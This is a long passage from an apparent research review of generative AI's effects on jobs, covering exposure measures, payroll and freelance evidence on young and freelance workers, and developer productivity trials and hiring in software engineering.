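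Their main example compares two clerical jobs that both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices but kept counting and stocking. The table shows what happened to each job, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
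|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, whether those tasks were expert or not. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Their model assumes a demand elasticity above 1, but firms may not have needed more bookkeeping once it became cheap.

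The theory predicts opposite outcomes in the five fields depending on which tasks AI takes over. If AI reviews documents and lawyers still handle strategy, there should be fewer lawyers on higher pay. Commercial illustration could instead employ more people for less money if AI produces the finished drawings and people write the instructions and choose among the results. An illustrator could then lose income while the official job count rises.

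Firms can also regroup tasks into different jobs, which Autor and Thompson's model leaves out. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a senior job can survive while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. For example, a law firm could keep a partner but cut the paralegal who reviewed documents. Separate exposure scores for each occupation wouldn't capture this, because the paralegal's job depends on how the firm reorganizes the partner's.

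### Licensing, liability, copyright, contracts and buyers' tastes

These models mostly assume that firms use AI wherever it is cheaper or better. Several obstacles can prevent that, and they can protect jobs in one field but do little in another.

**Licensing** reserves some work for qualified people, as in law. Richmond notes that court reporters are among the most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most jurisdictions a person must certify each transcript. Licensing also limits the effect that Autor and Thompson describe because, as Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, people without a license can't enter a job even if AI makes it easier, although AI might help them pass the exam. But a license doesn't protect the number of jobs. Richmond expects legal employment to fall if each lawyer can handle far more cases and lower prices attract few new clients.

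**Liability** means that a firm could lose a lawsuit over a wrong clause or a security flaw. Such a firm will pay a person to check AI's work, so in the worked example labor per unit would fall by less than 25 percent.

Copyright matters most when the buyer wants to own the result. US law protects only works with a human author, so a publisher may be unable to stop others from copying a character generated entirely by AI. This gives the publisher a reason to keep an illustrator involved, though perhaps for fewer hours.

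Contracts can restrict the use of AI, as union agreements do in film, or delay it until a client agrees. Because contracts expire, they affect the timing of job losses more reliably than the final number.

**Buyers' tastes** determine whether AI's work competes with a person's. Someone who buys a painting because of who made it will not accept a generated image at any price, while a shop that needs a picture for a sale banner may not care who or what made it. Richmond's measure of how much an occupation needs people leaves out general preferences for dealing with people, such as wanting to speak to a person when calling customer service, so it may understate how many jobs will last. Those preferences could also fade as people get used to AI.

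## What has happened so far to workers in exposed occupations?

US employment has kept growing in the occupations that score highest for exposure, though a little more slowly than in other occupations. The clearest losses are among employees in their early twenties and among freelancers. Economists disagree about how much of the young employees' losses AI caused.

### Employment and unemployment at all ages

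The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks how workers are spread across occupations. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in exposed occupations should fall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes a labor market that stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The mix of occupations looked much as it had in the early years of the personal computer and the internet, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). The lab's October 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

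The occupational mix is a crude measure. If publishers stopped hiring junior copywriters but kept their senior ones, the mix would hardly change for years.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, looked for damage in several places for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization. They used five exposure measures, with the Felten index as the main one, and sorted workers into five equal groups. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts one change from the other:

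0.30 − 0.94 = −0.64

Exposed workers did better by 0.64 points, but this is weak evidence that AI helped them, because the groups differ in other ways. Men make up 70 percent of the least exposed fifth, and its workers have less education and lower pay.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found no increase in exposed workers leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed occupations. Two of their five exposure measures showed a small relative rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, of 0.2 percentage points with the GPT-4 ratings from "GPTs are GPTs" and 0.3 percentage points with a similar index. Language models produced both sets of ratings, and Yin and colleagues found that changing the model can change the estimated effect on jobs. The study also covers an early period, when only about 9 percent of US firms said they used AI to produce goods or services.

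At Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent who had none. Unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group since ChatGPT's release, but the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They estimate that their test would detect a gap of about 1 percentage point. It would clearly show a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3 to 6 percent, but not a rise as small as the one on Eckhardt and Goldschlag's two measures.

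Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had better information about who uses AI. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and legal professionals, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, so employers had little saved time to turn into job cuts or raises. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could finish long software tasks, so they provide little evidence about developers in 2026.

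Johnston and Makridis, using data through 2024, found that US employment rose more in sectors with higher exposure, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). A sector can grow while its exposed occupations shrink, if cheaper production brings in enough new business.

### Jobs for workers aged 22 to 25

The main evidence of losses among employees comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and sorted occupations into five equal groups by their beta scores. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to the least exposed. This estimate controls for changes that affect a whole firm in a given month, so a company-wide hiring freeze, for example, would not count as an effect of exposure.

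Their August 2026 update covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It leads with a simpler comparison. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If there were 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there would have been 110 had they kept pace, and there are now 89:

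89 / 110 = 0.81

Young workers in exposed jobs are 19 percent below where they would have been. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure, so it has grown by four percentage points in less than a year.

The 16 and 19 percent figures come from different methods and do not form a trend. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they prefer the simpler 19 percent figure because it needs no modeling choices. They also acknowledge that the estimates with firm-level controls are more sensitive than the simple comparison to improving the match between ADP's occupation codes and the exposure scores, and to filling in missing occupation codes. Those estimates still point to a decline, but their precision varies from sample to sample. The 19 percent figure therefore describes ADP's clients well but is weaker evidence about the cause of the decline.

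Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent over the same period. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total.

Growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the young workers' losses in more exposed ones. The most exposed two-fifths of occupations held 57 percent of this age group's jobs in 2022, so the 11 percent fall in those occupations alone would have cut the group's total employment by about 6 percent. The total fell by only 1.9 percent. Payroll records can't show whether the graduates who missed out on the more exposed jobs were the same people who took the less exposed ones.

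The decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations came from less hiring. Young workers in these occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. Mass layoffs would have made them more likely to leave.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of Claude conversations to score each occupation for automation and augmentation, then analyzed both scores together with total AI use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation rise in the automation score was associated with job growth about 10 percentage points lower. Augmentation and total use had no significant relationship with jobs in this age group. Among workers aged 41 to 49, a similar rise in the augmentation score was associated with job growth about 2.4 points higher.

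Researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from books and courses, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. A new paralegal knows the rules for citing cases, while an experienced one also knows which judge rejects late filings. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. But this relationship is no longer significant after controlling for the share of workers with college degrees, so it may partly reflect a weak job market for graduates.

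### Other data on young workers

Massenkoff and McCrory measured how often workers aged 22 to 25 start a new job each month. Monthly entry into occupations with no observed exposure stayed at about 2 percent, while entry into the most exposed ones fell by about half a percentage point. The two rates diverged in 2024. Entry into exposed jobs averaged 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a barely statistically significant drop. They found no such drop for workers over 25. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat, but that figure leaves out many first-time job seekers because they have no previous occupation to report.

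The gap is much larger in ADP's payroll data than in government survey data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, employment of the youngest workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, and the margin of error includes zero. The comparable gap in the ADP sample is 13.2 points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced most of the difference to education, health and public administration, where the payroll data show a small shortfall in exposed jobs and the survey shows a gain of 24.5 points. Recent changes to the survey's population weights may account for some of that gain. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at −23.1 points in the payroll data and −21.3 in the survey. These industries include software companies, law firms, publishers and film studios,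 so the payroll result is more believable for employers in the five fields than for the economy as a whole.

ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm. Jobs that large employers no longer offer may have moved to start-ups, which the sample underrepresents.

Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, found in government records that hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, but the Stanford lab says some of the trend may have begun earlier. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a separate Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among new graduates with the most AI-exposed college majors was 5 percentage points lower at first, and their earnings were 13 percent lower. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

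Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, the months when graduates enter the job market. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. Counting people who say they want a job but aren't looking for one made the recent graduates' unemployment rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly in 2026 either.

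The two studies can both be right, because unemployment is a poor measure of harm to people who can't afford to wait for the job they trained for. A journalism graduate who takes a lower-paid job in a shop, for example, counts as employed.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) found in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* that British job postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5 percent lower than they would have been if the earlier relationship between exposure and hiring had continued. They read this as early evidence of displacement. But in *Nine Raters, One Index*, the same team found a combined effect close to zero after allowing for remote work, so the 5.5 percent figure is weak evidence of displacement.

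### Interest rates, over-hiring, remote work and education

Researchers agree that young people in exposed occupations have had a hard time in the United States, but they disagree about the cause. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) call the AI diagnosis flawed, partly because of the timing. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Postings for exposed jobs fell more than others, but the fall began in 2022, before the release, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and firms that stop expanding usually stop hiring beginners first.

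Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, their sensitivity data come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, and do not separate young workers from old. The reply therefore weakens the interest rate explanation but does not rule it out.

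They conceded more on timing, attributing the falls before 2024 at least partly to other causes. They did so because, with firm-level controls, the relative decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. A decline that began then fits AI as a cause better than an earlier one, because few companies had changed how they worked within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

Fortune (2026) reports that other critics blame over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. The payroll data support part of this explanation. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the remaining 17 came afterwards. Over-hiring at technology companies can't easily explain the later fall, because the estimate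 hardly changes without computer occupations and is only slightly smaller without technology firms.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Firms may find it harder to train beginners remotely, and most jobs that can be done from home are exposed to AI. Using online career profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between exposure and junior hiring is much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could with ADP data and still found a link. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work.

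The table shows how the payroll estimate changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are alike in other respects. Each figure is the difference in job growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25. An estimate usually must be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant.

| Allowing for | Difference in job growth | Standard error |
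|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, cutting it in half and leaving it on the edge of statistical significance. The smaller figure is closer to the truth if the pandemic damaged students' schooling or if employers had hired too many graduates. But AI may reduce the value of college-taught knowledge most, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates, so few jobs there are similar enough in education to compare. Exposed young workers also fell behind in occupations that employ few graduates, which is evidence against a purely educational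 explanation.

Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that entry-level workers suffer in any market where firms neither hire nor fire much, and asks "where is the AI jobs crisis?" A general hiring slump does hurt beginners most, and it could hurt exposed occupations in particular because they recruit more people straight from college. But the payroll data show a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree.

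AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in exposed occupations since about 2024. It could explain anywhere from a small part to most of the hiring gap between these occupations and less exposed ones. No existing study can narrow that range much, because occupations that differ in exposure also differ in many other ways.

### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Employers rarely cut salaries, so a fall in demand may affect hiring long before it affects pay. Base pay also excludes bonuses, equity and commissions, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs.

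In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of Claude use. They estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment, and concluded that firms are keeping AI's gains by holding down wages. There is reason to doubt that explanation, because the fall was 24.3 percent for service workers and insignificant for top earners, who do much more of the work that people bring to Claude. Pay for low-wage service work rose unusually fast after the pandemic, so a return to normal growth could produce the same result.

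Averages can also hide changes in what employers pay for. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, used US survey data through June 2026 to estimate how much each extra year of schooling adds to pay. Before ChatGPT, it added about 7.5 percent in exposed occupations. That premium has since fallen by about 0.55 percentage points relative to less exposed occupations, so the advantage of having a four-year degree shrank by roughly 2 percent of pay.

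The value of early experience rose at the same time. An extra year of experience now adds about 0.26 points more than before for someone with three years' experience, and about 0.12 points less for someone with 25. This fits the explanation based on codified knowledge, since classroom learning lost value while learning in the first years on the job gained it. It also implies that people who can't get a first job miss out on experience that is becoming more valuable.

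The British index study found that the pay premium for AI-exposed tasks was about 12 percent lower in 2023–24 than in 2017. Most of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so AI can have caused only part of the fall.

### Freelancers

Payroll records miss freelance work, so researchers have turned to online platforms where clients post jobs. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied freelancers on Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. In the months after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as copyediting and proofreading, won about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less than those in less affected ones. The study also found similar losses among freelancers who do image work after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. Good reviews and a strong record did not reduce the losses,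 and the best freelancers may have lost slightly more.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, tracked about 1.4 million job posts by clients on a large freelancing platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared each type of work with jobs that depend more on manual skills. The table shows how far posts fell relative to those jobs, for writing and software after ChatGPT's release and for image work after the release of image generators.

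| Type of work | Relative change in job posts |
|---|---|
| Writing | −30% |
| Software, website and app development | −21% |
| Graphic design | −18% |
| 3D modeling | −16% |

These falls are much larger than the 2 percent that Hui and colleagues found, mainly because a post is a request for work, while Hui and colleagues counted the jobs that individual freelancers completed. If clients post fewer jobs and some freelancers leave the platform, those who stay can keep most of their work. Comparing kinds of work may also overstate the fall, since freelancers and clients could have moved from one kind to another.

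Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, sorted job posts on a freelancing platform into 116 skill groups. Demand for skills that ChatGPT can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent relative to its previous trend, with the largest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent, and demand for people who build chatbots nearly tripled. Within software, demand rose for some skills and fell for others. Demand for beginners fell even in the kinds of work that AI complements.

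Freelancers probably lost work sooner than employees because clients hire them for single tasks. An employer who uses AI to write product descriptions still needs the copywriter for meetings, planning and corrections, but a client who hired a freelancer only for the descriptions has no other work to offer. This may also explain why experience protected employees but not freelancers.

All three studies cover about the first year after the tools appeared. Many illustrators and writers also find clients through agents, referrals or their own websites, so a fall in job posts does not show how much total freelance income changed.

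### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million total layoffs and discharges in the US in a typical month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had earlier counted 17,375 US job cuts explicitly linked to AI in the first nine months of 2025, Axios reported.

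These counts depend on what companies choose to say. An executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are weak, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Commentators call this "AI washing." Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because it would anger staff and customers. Amazon has denied that it made its mass cuts because AI was displacing workers, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Yale Budget Lab's findings gave that denial some support. A company may also cut jobs to pay for data centers. AI is then the reason for the layoffs, even though no software has taken over anyone's work.

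Layoff counts also miss reduced hiring, which seems to be the main way employers have adjusted. For example, if a law firm hires six paralegals a year instead of ten, the reduction doesn't show up as layoffs.

*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows job losses in California using records of unemployment claims, which avoid the problem of employers' motives. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, it gives suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. National payroll data, by contrast, show no rise in departures. California has an unusually large technology industry, so its workers may be experiencing changes that will later reach the rest of the country, or may only be affected by that industry's slump.

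### Did the exposure scores predict the losses?

Exposure scores predicted very little about job growth across workers of all ages, but among young American employees they separated occupations that grew from occupations that shrank. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, job growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 4 points higher in the second fifth, 1 point lower in the third, 15 points lower in the fourth and 18 points lower in the most exposed. The large drop between the third and fourth fifths suggests that the scores sort jobs into two broad classes better than they rank them within each class.

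Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other measures, including the Felten indices and Microsoft's applicability score. With each one, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it seems, because Rai found that exposure scores mostly separate desk jobs from manual ones. Measures that share this feature would all show a slump in office hiring, whatever caused it. The Claude records provide more specific evidence, since the share of automated use predicted young workers' employment losses and the total amount of use did not. The beta score does not distinguish automated use from other use.

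The exposure scores matched outcomes better for freelancers. Writing had the highest scores of the five fields in the 2023 ratings and the largest fall in freelance job posts, followed by software and then image work. The match for image work is partly luck, because the ratings treated image generation as one kind of added software.

These studies provide almost no test of AI's effects on workers in law and film. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the jobs that can be done from home but have relatively low exposure, so their results for exposed occupations are mostly about other workers. Demirci and colleagues put video services in their comparison group, assuming that AI had not yet affected them. If freelancers did lose video work to AI during those months, the researchers could not have detected it with this method.

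## What has happened in software engineering?

Researchers know more about AI's effects in software than in the other four fields, because developers had the tools first and their output is easy to count. This makes software a useful reference case. AI now speeds up many developers, though probably by less than they believe. Employers advertise more software jobs than they did in early 2025, mostly for experienced people. But employment of developers in their early twenties had fallen by about a fifth by mid-2025.

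### Why code suits AI

Computers can run code, so an AI system that writes it can check much of its own work. It writes code, runs it against tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Suppose a function should add 8 percent sales tax to a price. A test runs the function on $100 and checks that the result is $108. If the result is $100.08, the system can work out that the function added 0.08 to the price instead of 8 percent of the price, and it can correct the mistake before a person looks at the code.

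AI companies can use the same kind of test to train models. A model attempts a very large number of programming problems and earns a reward for each solution that passes, with no human grader. Scores on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. No test as quick exists for a legal brief, which a judge may rule on months later, or for an illustration, which a client judges by taste.

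Tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. A program can pass all its tests and still expose a password or be hard for the next developer to change.

Developers also adopted AI early. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the developer types, became generally available in June 2022, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). ChatGPT followed five months later. Since then, many developers have moved to agents, which take an instruction, edit several files, run the tests and return a finished change. GitHub, where many developers store their code, reported in October 2026 that agents were involved in one in three pull requests, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review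 before it becomes part of the program. An agent's involvement could mean writing the whole change or only commenting on it.

### How much of the job is writing code?

Developers spend a minority of their working time writing code. In a review of research on coding tools, Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25 to 35 percent of the software development cycle. Dubach also reports that the monitoring company Software.com followed 250,000 developers and found that the median one codes for 52 minutes a day, or about 11 percent of a 40-hour week. The first figure is a share of a whole project, while the second is a share of one person's working time.

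The rest of the job includes finding out what users need, planning how the parts of a system fit together, testing, writing documentation, reviewing other developers' code, and maintaining programs already in use.

This limits how much a tool that only writes code can help. If a developer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and AI doubles the speed of coding, the same work takes 34 hours. Output per hour rises by 40/34 − 1, or about 18 percent. Even if the code took no time, the gain would be 40/28 − 1, or 43 percent. At Software.com's figure of 52 minutes of coding a day, doubling the speed of coding raises output per hour by only about 6 percent.

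Agents have raised this ceiling because they also test, debug and document. But they also add work, since someone has to check what they produce. In a 2025 survey that Dubach cites, 66 percent of developers named answers that were "almost right but not quite" as their main frustration with AI tools.

### Trials of Copilot at three companies

The first experiments used small, self-contained assignments. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how easy AI-assisted code is to maintain, describes one in which researchers recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a web server in JavaScript. Copilot raised productivity by 55.8 percent. Writing a small program from scratch is among the easiest tasks for an AI, so the result is weak evidence of how much Copilot helps with work on a large existing system.

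Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random group of developers access to Copilot before the others. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the trials, and the researchers analyzed the data. The combined sample had 4,867 developers, most of them from the electronics manufacturer. Accenture supplied 320. Microsoft supplied 1,521, after the researchers removed non-developers and some others from an original 1,746 people.

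Across the three trials, developers with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks, measured in pull requests. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it.

The trials are also old. According to a Korean summary of the paper, jaeminson's *(논문 요약) The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, they began at Microsoft in September 2022 and at Accenture in July 2023. At the time, Copilot offered completions for the code a developer was typing. In 2022 it ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model that is different from the agent OpenAI now sells under the same name.

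### METR's trials with experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from large, mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

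The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 percent.

The METR slowdown conflicts less with the company trials than it seems to. Cui and colleagues counted finished tasks, while Becker and colleagues timed each one. Copilot helped beginners most, whereas the METR developers had detailed knowledge of their own projects that the model lacked. The METR estimate is also imprecise because the study had only 16 developers, and the slowdown ranges from 2 to 39 percent. The more lasting finding may be the gap between perceived and measured speed, because most claims about AI and productivity come from people describing their own work.

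METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among developers. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some developers also ran an agent on one task while working on another, which made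 their time hard to record. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analyzed the data and found a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, but neither figure includes the tasks that developers held back.

The table puts the trials side by side.

| Trial | AI tested | Developers | Result with AI | Plausible range |
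|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, from 2022 | Copilot code completions | 4,867 | 26% more tasks | 6% to 46% more |
| Becker and colleagues, February–June 2025 | Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | 19% more time per task | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | Latest tools, including agents | 10 | 18% less time per task | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | Latest tools, including agents | 47 | 4% less time per task | 15% less to 9% more |

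The best figures for 2026 are self-reports, which have the weaknesses that the 2025 trial exposed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not matter much.

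Even the lower figure may be inflated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both were exaggerating. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

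### What agents could do by the end of 2026

No trial has measured developers' speed with the agents of late 2026, which can do far more than the tools in the table. METR estimates a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to Dubach, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours (719 minutes), and time horizons had been doubling roughly every 128 days since 2023. Several stronger models have come out since Opus 4.6. METR notes that its test tasks are tidier than real production work, so progress on messy projects may be slower.

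Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed 7,524 changes that about 500 contributors made to the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work estimated at more than 24 hours. The models' estimates may be inaccurate, and typical companies probably lag behind this project because its contributors include people who build coding agents for a living.

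### Young developers, programmers and unemployment

Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 percent between October 2022 and July 2025, according to Sivan's newsletter on the first version of the payroll study. Tech Times UK reports a fall of nearly 20 percent since 2024, citing Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*. The *Index* also gives a 16 percent fall for young workers in exposed fields, which matches the payroll study's data for September 2025, so both *Index* figures probably come from that study. If so, part of the fall in developer employment happened before 2024.

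The official count of computer programmers, who mostly write code to other people's specifications, has dropped for all ages. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* that the count was at its lowest since 1980. It fell by 27.5 percent in two years, while the number of software developers fell by 0.3 percent, according to Slashdot's *US Programming Jobs Plunge 27.5% in Two Years*. Since there are about 14 developers for every programmer, the two occupations combined shrank by only about 2 percent. Some of the drop in programmers may reflect changed job titles, because an employer who gives a programmer some design work can start calling that person a developer.

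Unemployment figures show little evidence of an effect from AI. The national rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Anthropic's comparison found no clear rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but it misses many first-time job seekers.

### Job postings and hiring

Software job postings have recovered part of what they lost. Indeed Hiring Lab found that US software postings rose by almost 15 percent between the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7 percent. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent, with some jobs counted in both groups.

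The 15 percent rise depends on the starting date. An earlier report, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), found that software postings in late January 2026 were 31.8 percent below their February 2020 level and only 0.8 percent higher than a year earlier. Together, the two reports imply that postings dropped sharply between January and February 2025. Measured from January 2025, the rise to June 2026 is only about 7 percent. This calculation is rough because Indeed may have revised its seasonal adjustments between reports, but it weakens the link between the recovery and the launch of one product.

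In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) found that open engineering roles at technology companies worldwide had grown by 44 percent since January 2024, while US hiring of engineers had fallen by 17 percent. Annual hiring of software engineers by US companies peaked at 239,000 in 2022 and has fallen every year since, to about 113,000 in the year to April 2026. Growth in openings has slowed to 2.5 percent in the past year.

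Rachitsky's explanation is that good engineers have become harder to recruit. This doesn't fit well with the trouble beginners have finding work, unless companies want only experienced people. Another possibility is that generative AI makes job advertisements easy to write, so employers post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this as a reason to distrust postings data. Either way, hiring numbers are better evidence about work than the number of advertisements.

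### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of software developers will rise 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, to 1,892,600, compared with 3 percent growth across all occupations. It attributes the rise in developers to demand for AI products, internet-connected devices and computer security. The bureau's latest projection for computer programmers is a 7.3 percent fall over the same decade, with 4,400 openings a year, according to Wagedex, a site that republishes official labor data.

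The two projections point in opposite directions because the bureau expects the occupations to divide the work differently. An earlier projection, quoted by the careers site Vault, attributed the decline in programmers partly to companies automating repetitive programming tasks with AI and other technology, and partly to developers taking over the more skilled tasks.

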